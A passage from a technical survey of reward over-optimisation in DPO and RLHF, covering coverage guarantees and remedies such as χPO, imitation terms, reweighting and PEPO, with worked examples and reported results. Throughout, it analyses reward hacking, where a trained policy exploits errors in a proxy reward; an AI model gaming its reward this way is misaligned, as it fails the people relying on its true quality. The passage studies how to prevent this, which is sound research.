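The full expression also depends on the range of rewards and the number of candidate policies. Theorists use the term single-policy concentrability when the requirement depends on the comparator's coefficient rather than on those of all candidate policies. A less robust method needs more data as the largest coefficient of any candidate policy grows, even if the comparator's own coefficient is small. Huang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that DPO is such a method.

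In the example, the natural comparator always gives A and has a coefficient of 2, while the worst-covered policy always gives C and has a coefficient of 100. If the other terms are equal, a method that depends on the worst-covered policy needs 50 times as much data to reach the same guarantee. The reference policy can also serve as the comparator, with a coefficient of 1, so a robust method with enough data will seldom do much worse than the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the reference as their threshold.

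This standard separates avoidable harm from harm caused by a lack of information. In Huang and colleagues' example, 100 comparisons happen to include neither of two rare responses, so no method could learn their values from the data, and missing the better one is unavoidable. But the data do show that a common response is safe, so a method that abandons it for a rare one uses the data poorly.

The standard is a guarantee about what a method does with high probability, so a single policy can't violate it. A robust method should make a result like the example's final policy improbable once it has enough data to compete with always giving A.

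The guarantee also requires the policy class to contain the policy that maximises the true reward minus Huang and colleagues' penalty. Gopalan and colleagues' one-parameter policy class doesn't contain that policy, so the guarantee doesn't apply to their example, even though its coverage is good.

Another assumption is that the responses in the dataset come from the reference policy. Rashidinejad and Tian point out that developers often reuse data from other models. Their propositions allow for such data, so they don't contradict Huang and colleagues' guarantees. When a response is common under the reference policy but almost absent from the data, C(π) makes the coverage look better than it is.

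### Where the definitions disagree

The next table applies the definitions to the final policy in the example, to Gopalan and colleagues' example, and to Ono and colleagues' DPO run on Reddit summaries. In that run, the win rate ended slightly below its peak but far above its starting point.

| Definition | Needs a proxy? | Three-response example | Gopalan and colleagues' example | Ono and colleagues' DPO run |
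|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite rankings | Yes | Hacking | Hacking | No reversal between start and end |
| Correlated proxy | Yes | Hacking | Not hacking | Not hacking |
| Peak and fall | No | Over-optimised | No rise before the fall | Slightly over-optimised |
| Type I and Type II | Yes, with its labels | Neither type | Neither type | Unknown |
| Coverage | No | Applies to methods, not single policies | Outside its assumptions | Applies to methods, not single policies |

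Ono and colleagues' reinforcement learning policy, trained with Dr. GRPO, had lost most of its improvement by the end of training. Most researchers would regard that as a clear failure, but it doesn't meet Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold for reward hacking because the final policy is still better than the reference.

Comparing the checkpoint with the peak win rate to the final checkpoint would capture the collapse. For Dr. GRPO, the comparison can use the fixed reward model from training. If that model's score rose while the win rate fell, Skalse and colleagues' condition holds for those two checkpoints. For DPO, the result may depend on which checkpoint's implicit reward the experimenter uses, unless a separate reward model scores both policies. The experimenter could then check whether that model's score and the win rate rank the policies in opposite orders, but such a reversal would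 not show that the DPO policy had hacked the score, because training never optimised it.

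## What the remedies show about the cause

If a change to training removes one suspected cause and quality stops falling, that cause becomes more plausible. However, the evidence is usually ambiguous because most remedies also keep the policy closer to the reference model, which would help under any of the three views.

Huang and colleagues ask whether over-optimisation is avoidable, which all three views leave open. Preference data cover only some of the possible responses, so they may lack the information needed to prevent over-optimisation, in which case no algorithm can help. Or the data may contain enough information, but existing algorithms use it poorly.

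The four-response example shows both problems. No algorithm could learn which of the rare responses, X or Y, is better, but a better algorithm than DPO could avoid switching from the safe response to Y.

### A penalty that grows with the probability ratio

Huang and colleagues blame the KL penalty, which grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities under the trained and reference policies. In the earlier three-response example, the final policy has a KL divergence of 3.15 nats and a coverage coefficient of 61. If the reference policy gave C once in a million responses instead of once in a hundred, the data would contain far less information about C. The KL divergence would rise to only 10.3 nats, while the coverage coefficient would rise to about 608,000.

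Their remedy, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), adds a χ² penalty, which grows with the ratio itself. Write z for π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). With both penalties in the objective, the optimal policy satisfies

r(x, y) = β(z + log z) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The term that depends only on the prompt cancels when two responses are compared, as in the derivation of DPO, so the new loss is the DPO loss with z + log z in place of log z. The KL penalty is still needed because a χ² penalty alone can make the optimal probability of a poor response exactly zero, where the equation fails. The log z term, which comes from the KL penalty, prevents this by going to minus infinity as z approaches zero.

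When rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy with a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β). With a χ² penalty, the limit is about 1 + R/β. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000 with KL and 11 with χ².

The next table applies both methods to the four-response example, when each has settled on the same wrong reward, which favours Y.

| β | DPO: safe response | DPO: Y | DPO: true reward | χPO: safe response | χPO: Y | χPO: true reward |
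|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.002 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The same β imposes a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO, so it is fairer to compare each method's best result at any β, which is about 0.42 for DPO and 0.48 for χPO. Always giving the safe response would earn 0.5. χPO can still fail, and by β = 0.001 it gives Y almost every time. But over a wide range of β, it uses what the data show about the safe response without relying on the reward of Y.

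Both methods have the same error in their reward, and the harm depends on how strongly the penalty restrains the policy. This fits the view that the implicit reward is a proxy like any other. Huang and colleagues also prove a similar guarantee for RLHF with an explicit reward model and a slightly modified χ² penalty. Since the remedy works for both kinds of reward, the results suggest that DPO and RLHF share this part of the problem.

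### What the new loss does to unseen responses

χPO also changes the freedom on which the third view depends. The DPO loss stays the same if both responses in a pair lose probability in the same proportion. The χPO loss doesn't, because z itself now enters the gap as well as its logarithm.

In Fisch and colleagues' example, DPO has a lower loss for a policy that gives A 1% of the time and B 0.001% than for one that gives A 90% of the time and B 1%. χPO with β = 1 reverses the order, with a loss of 0.0010 for the first policy and 0.0006 for the second. Lowering B's probability further in the first policy would give it the lower loss again.

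χPO still leaves some of this freedom. When two conflicting labels make the best gap zero, its loss is the same for any value of z that the two responses share, so probability can still move to a response outside the data. Huang and colleagues' theory rules out extreme cases by assuming that the gap in implicit reward between any two responses is bounded. Their loss clips the gap for labelled pairs, but this doesn't enforce the bound for unseen responses.

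### The guarantee and its limits

The proof works because a χ² penalty grows faster than the error in the reward. For a policy π with coverage coefficient C(π), the error is at most about ε√C(π), where ε is the reward's root-mean-square error under the reference policy. The penalty grows in proportion to C(π), so it eventually exceeds any error of that size.

A KL penalty may stay smaller than the possible error however far the policy moves from the reference policy. For example, when ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the error of a policy that always gives one response can reach 1 if the reference policy gives that response once in 100 times. The KL penalty is then 0.46 and the χ² penalty is about 10. If the reference policy gives the response once in 10,000 times, the error can reach 10, but the KL penalty rises only to 0.92, while the χ² penalty rises to about 1,000.

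For any comparator policy π*, the resulting shortfall in true reward is at most roughly

ε√C(π*) + βC(π*) + ε²/β

The middle term is the error from excessive caution, which grows with β, and the last is the error from over-optimisation, which shrinks as β grows. The best β balances them, but it depends on C(π*), which developers don't know in advance. If they set β without knowing it, the amount of data they need grows with the square of C(π*) rather than with C(π*). The bound also contains a factor, exp(2R), that grows exponentially with the range of rewards and is about 22,000 for rewards between 0 and 5. Huang and colleagues attribute this exponential dependence to the Bradley–Terry model and note that earlier guarantees also have it.

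These results answer the opening question only for Bradley–Terry preferences. If people's preferences can form cycles, there may be no best response. The usual goal is then a minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which the data cover a minimax winner well, because the winner makes no response more than twice as likely as the reference policy does. They prove that, however many comparisons it has, every algorithm has an average shortfall of at least 1/8 on at least one of the two problems, on a scale where a minimax winner scores 0 and the worst possible score is 2.

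If a single reward explains the preferences, an algorithm can aim to match the policies that the data cover and ignore the rest. This may not work when preferences are cyclic, because whether a covered response is unbeatable depends on how it does against responses the data don't cover, and those comparisons may be missing. An iterative version of χPO has a guarantee for cyclic preferences, but only if the data cover a strong challenger to each policy. So over-optimisation can result from missing information even when the data cover the best policy well.

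### Results on Reddit summaries

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarising Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries of 512 posts against reference summaries, and each figure is the average of three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
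| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the standard settings (first row), the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO does better when β is too small or training lasts too long, so the choice of settings matters less, but it doesn't clearly improve on a well-tuned DPO policy. It also ended at a lower KL divergence than DPO for the same β, as the theory predicts.

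The experiment tests that theory only loosely. For stability, Huang and colleagues used a more general formula with two extra parameters, which they tuned in a small search. DPO had no corresponding parameters to tune. In most reported settings, the penalty appears to be weaker than χ² but still stronger than KL. Huang and colleagues describe χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the table covers only one.

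χPO's win rate at β = 0.05 still fell by eight points between the second and fourth pass. Repeated passes are a typical cause of over-fitting, so the new penalty may not deal with that problem. The extra parameters also differed between these two runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. It compares several earlier remedies with a new one on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. At β = 0.01, χPO was the only earlier method that avoided over-optimisation on Reddit summaries. With β = 0.05 and one pass through Anthropic's conversations, however, over-optimisation wasn't severe, and χPO's extra caution lowered its win rate against the preferred replies to 67.2%, compared with 71.1% for DPO.

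### Adding an imitation term

A simpler way to keep the policy near familiar responses is to train it to imitate them while it learns from preferences. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, add such a term to the DPO loss. In Huang and colleagues' notation, the combined loss is

L(θ) − α E_ref[β log π_θ(y|x)]

where L(θ) is the DPO loss, the average is over responses from the reference policy, and α sets the strength of imitation. In practice, developers often imitate the preferred responses in the dataset instead. Apart from a constant, the added term is αβ times the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π_θ).

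The imitation term is meant to supply pessimism, which means valuing a response by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data. A pessimistic method looks for the policy with the largest advantage over the reference under the least favourable plausible reward. This requires minimising over rewards for each policy and then maximising over policies, which is impractical for a language model. Swapping the two steps makes the problem much easier, because the best policy for a given reward has a known formula. Its advantage over the reference, after the KL penalty, is β KL(π_ref‖π). The search over rewards then becomes minimising the DPO loss plus the imitation term.

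Huang and colleagues object that the swap is valid only if the set of possible rewards is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The rewards a neural network can express don't form a convex set. In the four-response example, the only possible rewards are one that favours X and one that favours Y. The reference policy produces X and Y equally often, so the two corresponding policies have the same imitation score, and adding the term at any strength doesn't favour one over the other.

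A convex set would also contain the average of the two rewards, which assigns 0.5 to each of X, Y and the safe response, and the imitation term would select it. At β = 0.1, the resulting policy gives the safe response 97% of the time and has a true reward of 0.50, compared with 0.20 for the policy that favours Y.

A version with two prompts extends the failure to every β. With probability at least 6%, the imitation method's shortfall is at least 1/16 when β is small, and shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n when β is larger, where n is the number of comparisons. χPO's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would halve 1/log n and divide 1/√n by about 32. The example relies on training choosing the wrong one of two equally good fits, and a real network can express far more than two rewards. The example therefore disproves the general guarantee but does not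 show that the method usually fails.

Adding an imitation term to DPO has done poorly in experiments, though these come from groups promoting other methods. Nguyen and colleagues found that this version still over-optimised on Reddit summaries at β = 0.01, and that it won 66.5% of comparisons on Anthropic's conversations, 4.6 points below ordinary DPO. If the damage came mainly from preferred responses losing probability, a term that raises their probability should help a lot. The weak results fit Rafailov and colleagues' finding that some of this loss accompanies improvement. A stronger imitation term might do better, but it would also leave the policy closer to a copy of the reference.

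### Changing the targets and the labels

Fisch and colleagues' remedy is a more direct test of the over-fitting view. They first train an explicit reward model, then train the policy so that the gap in its implicit reward matches the explicit one:

L(θ) = E[(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) − u)²]

Here u is the implicit reward of y_1 minus that of y_2. This process is called distillation. The reward model supplies a finite target for u, so a single label no longer pushes u towards infinity. The policy can still learn the reward model's mistakes, so Fisch and colleagues also use a family of reward models, chosen so that at least one is likely to be reasonable.

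"Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation" reports that distilling from a family of reward models made policies more robust to shifts in the distribution of preference annotations. The finite reward targets address over-fitting, while using several models guards against errors in any one of them. The result therefore supports both over-fitting and proxy error as causes. The method also makes DPO less distinct from RLHF in practice, because the policy learns from an explicit reward, though without reinforcement learning.

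Rashidinejad and Tian likewise combine two remedies, one for each type of chance error they define. Their method, POWER, maximises a robust reward together with a weighted form of entropy to stop poor responses from benefiting from lucky labels. They add dynamic labels to protect good responses from unlucky labels. Dynamic labels change during training so that untrustworthy pairs have less and less effect. The combination, POWER-DL, scored up to 13.0 points above DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 11.5 points above it on Arena-Hard, another test of instruction-following.

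These gains suggest that unreliable labels are a real problem for DPO. They don't show how much of the fall after the peak comes from them, because a method can raise benchmark scores without changing what happens when training goes too far. More reliable labels would help under either the proxy view or the over-fitting view.

### Reweighting the offline loss

Nguyen and colleagues aim their remedy at the cause proposed by the third view, and ask how the DPO loss restrains the policy. The part of the loss that needs no labels pulls the gap in implicit reward, u, back towards zero. When u is small, this part is approximately a constant plus u²/8. Tang and colleagues had shown that if the responses come from the current policy, minimising this squared term has the same effect on the policy as the KL penalty, up to a constant factor. In offline training, the responses come from an earlier policy,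 so the two effects match well only near the start.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has four possible responses, where they compare the direction of the squared term's update with that of the true KL penalty. The directions agree closely when β is large. As β shrinks and the policy moves away, the agreement falls quickly, and the directions can even become opposed.

They argue that the offline squared term lowers the probability of the labelled responses and so moves probability elsewhere. Their formula has one part that lowers these responses and another that raises those that have lost probability, and the two balance on average. The squared term therefore pulls the labelled responses' log-ratios towards one another without controlling their common level, which is the freedom that Rafailov and colleagues described.

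Importance sampling is a standard way to correct for data drawn from the wrong distribution. Nguyen and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by

w = [π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] × [π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

Importance weighting gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would often produce and less to those it now rarely produces. If the data came from the reference policy, the weighted average equals the one from training on fresh pairs from the current policy, and the squared term again matches the KL penalty.

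A few pairs can have very large weights, because the ratio for a whole response is a product over all its tokens. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the weight w at ε, accepting some bias in exchange for stability. They describe taking the smaller of w and ε, but their printed formula takes the larger, which would set a minimum instead of a maximum. The best value of ε they tested was about 2.7.

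In the three-response example, the pair of A and B has a weight of 1 at the start and 0.64 at the midpoint. Under the final policy, which mostly gives C, the weight would be 0.016, so the pair would have almost no further influence. Reweighting has no information about C and cannot pull the policy back, but it gradually shrinks the updates that move probability away from both labelled responses.

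Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries with β at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the results after up to two passes through the data. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of the other remedies, including DPO with a length penalty, peaked after 30 to 40% of the training data and then declined. The reweighted policy kept improving or held steady, with a much lower KL divergence from the reference. At β = 0.1, it moved further from the reference than the other policies did and had a higher win rate, so staying close to the reference doesn't fully explain its advantage.

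The improvement was smaller on other data. With β = 0.05 and one pass through Anthropic's conversations, reweighting raised the win rate from 71.1% to 74.0%, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0 it scored 6.3%, between DPO's 5.8% and χPO's 6.9%.

Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping. The average weight falls during training, so the updates shrink and the policy settles at a KL divergence of around 30 nats. The small weights on pairs the policy has moved away from explain this better than the paper's own explanation, which is that the weighted loss gives no updates for responses the reference policy could never give. A language model gives every response some probability, so there are no such responses.

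The results fit the view that the offline loss does not constrain unseen responses, since the remedy targets that flaw and works best at small β. But any method that halts training near the peak would prevent the later decline, whatever caused it. A comparison with DPO stopped at the same KL divergence would help show whether the remedy works by correcting the flaw or by halting training early.

### Sampling fresh responses

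Reweighting imitates online training, and Song and colleagues show that a small amount of real sampling can reduce how much the preference data must cover. They prove that offline methods such as DPO need data covering essentially every response to reach the best policy. Online RLHF needs coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's own responses, which keeps the policy in that region.

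Song and colleagues' hybrid method keeps the preference loss on the fixed dataset and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh responses, which need no labels or reward model scores. They report that the hybrid performs better than DPO.

This is the most specific evidence among the remedies for the third view. Ordinary online training also brings in new labels, which could help under any of the views. The hybrid adds only a restraint on where the policy moves, which the offline loss lacks, and no information about which responses are better.

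A KL penalty on responses sampled during training can't fully prevent over-optimisation, because RLHF already uses one and still over-optimises. The penalty removes the extra freedom that offline training gives the policy, but an error in the reward can still steer the policy towards worse responses. Generating responses throughout training also gives up much of the simplicity that made DPO attractive.

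### When the data come from another model

χPO and importance weighting both assume that the responses in the dataset came from the reference policy. UltraFeedback breaks this assumption, since it contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't compute. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, show how this can mislead χPO.

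In one simulation there are three possible responses, and the best one makes up 93% of the data, but the reference policy gives it only 0.025% of the time. The coverage coefficient for always giving the best response is therefore 4,000 when calculated from the reference policy and about 1.1 when calculated from the data. χPO discounts this response's high reward as unreliable, even though the data cover it well, and chooses a worse one. DPO also fails, because it overrates a response that is rare in the data. When the reference policy matches the data, χPO does better than DPO.

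Barla and colleagues instead measure uncertainty by the disagreement between policies. Their method, PEPO, splits the dataset into parts and trains a separate policy on each with a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. The policies share one frozen model and differ only in small sets of added weights, so the extra memory is modest. PEPO combines the policies by correcting for each one's overall scale, giving each response the lowest probability any policy then assigns it, and rescaling the results to sum to one.

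Suppose one policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.20, 0.02 and 0.78, and another gives them 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Leaving aside the scale correction, taking the lower probability for each response gives 0.20, 0.02 and 0.01, which rescale to 0.87, 0.09 and 0.04. C would become common only if both policies gave it substantial probability. PEPO can sample from this combination by drawing a response from one policy and accepting it with a probability that depends on the others. Here it would accept 23% of draws, so each accepted response would take about four draws on average.

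PEPO's guarantee, like χPO's, depends on how well the data cover the comparator policy. Barla and colleagues prove it only for policies that set the probability of each response separately, and the amount of data required grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which is extremely large for a language model. They call extending the result to general policy classes an open problem.

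Experiments comparing DPO with PEPO trained models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and measured how often a GPT-based judge on AlpacaEval 2.0 preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model it started from. DPO's win rate rose over the first few passes through the data and then dropped. PEPO's win rate, with two or three policies, rose and stayed up. The next table gives each method's win rate at its best checkpoint.

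| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The large experiments combined the policies token by token, which is faster than the procedure in the theory. Each policy also trained on only part of the data, so it made fewer updates per pass than DPO, which alone could delay a decline. Using too many policies made the results worse on two of the models, because each policy had too little data.

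Barla and colleagues also tested stopping DPO when its loss on held-out pairs was lowest. This selected the wrong checkpoint, and better win rates tended to go with higher held-out loss. If the damage were ordinary over-fitting to the labels, held-out loss should have been a useful warning. The result is consistent with the argument that accuracy on familiar pairs is weak evidence about the responses a trained policy writes.

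PEPO's success is harder to assign to a single view. Policies trained on separate parts of the data will disagree about a response whose high reward comes from a few lucky labels, which fits both the over-fitting view and Rashidinejad and Tian's account of reward hacking. They may also disagree about unseen responses, where the loss allows each policy to move differently. But they share the same starting model and learn from the same kind of labels, so they will probably agree on an error that comes from a pattern throughout the dataset. If every part of the data slightly favours longer answers, each policy can learn to write answers that are too long, and taking the lowest probability across policies won't remove the excess length.
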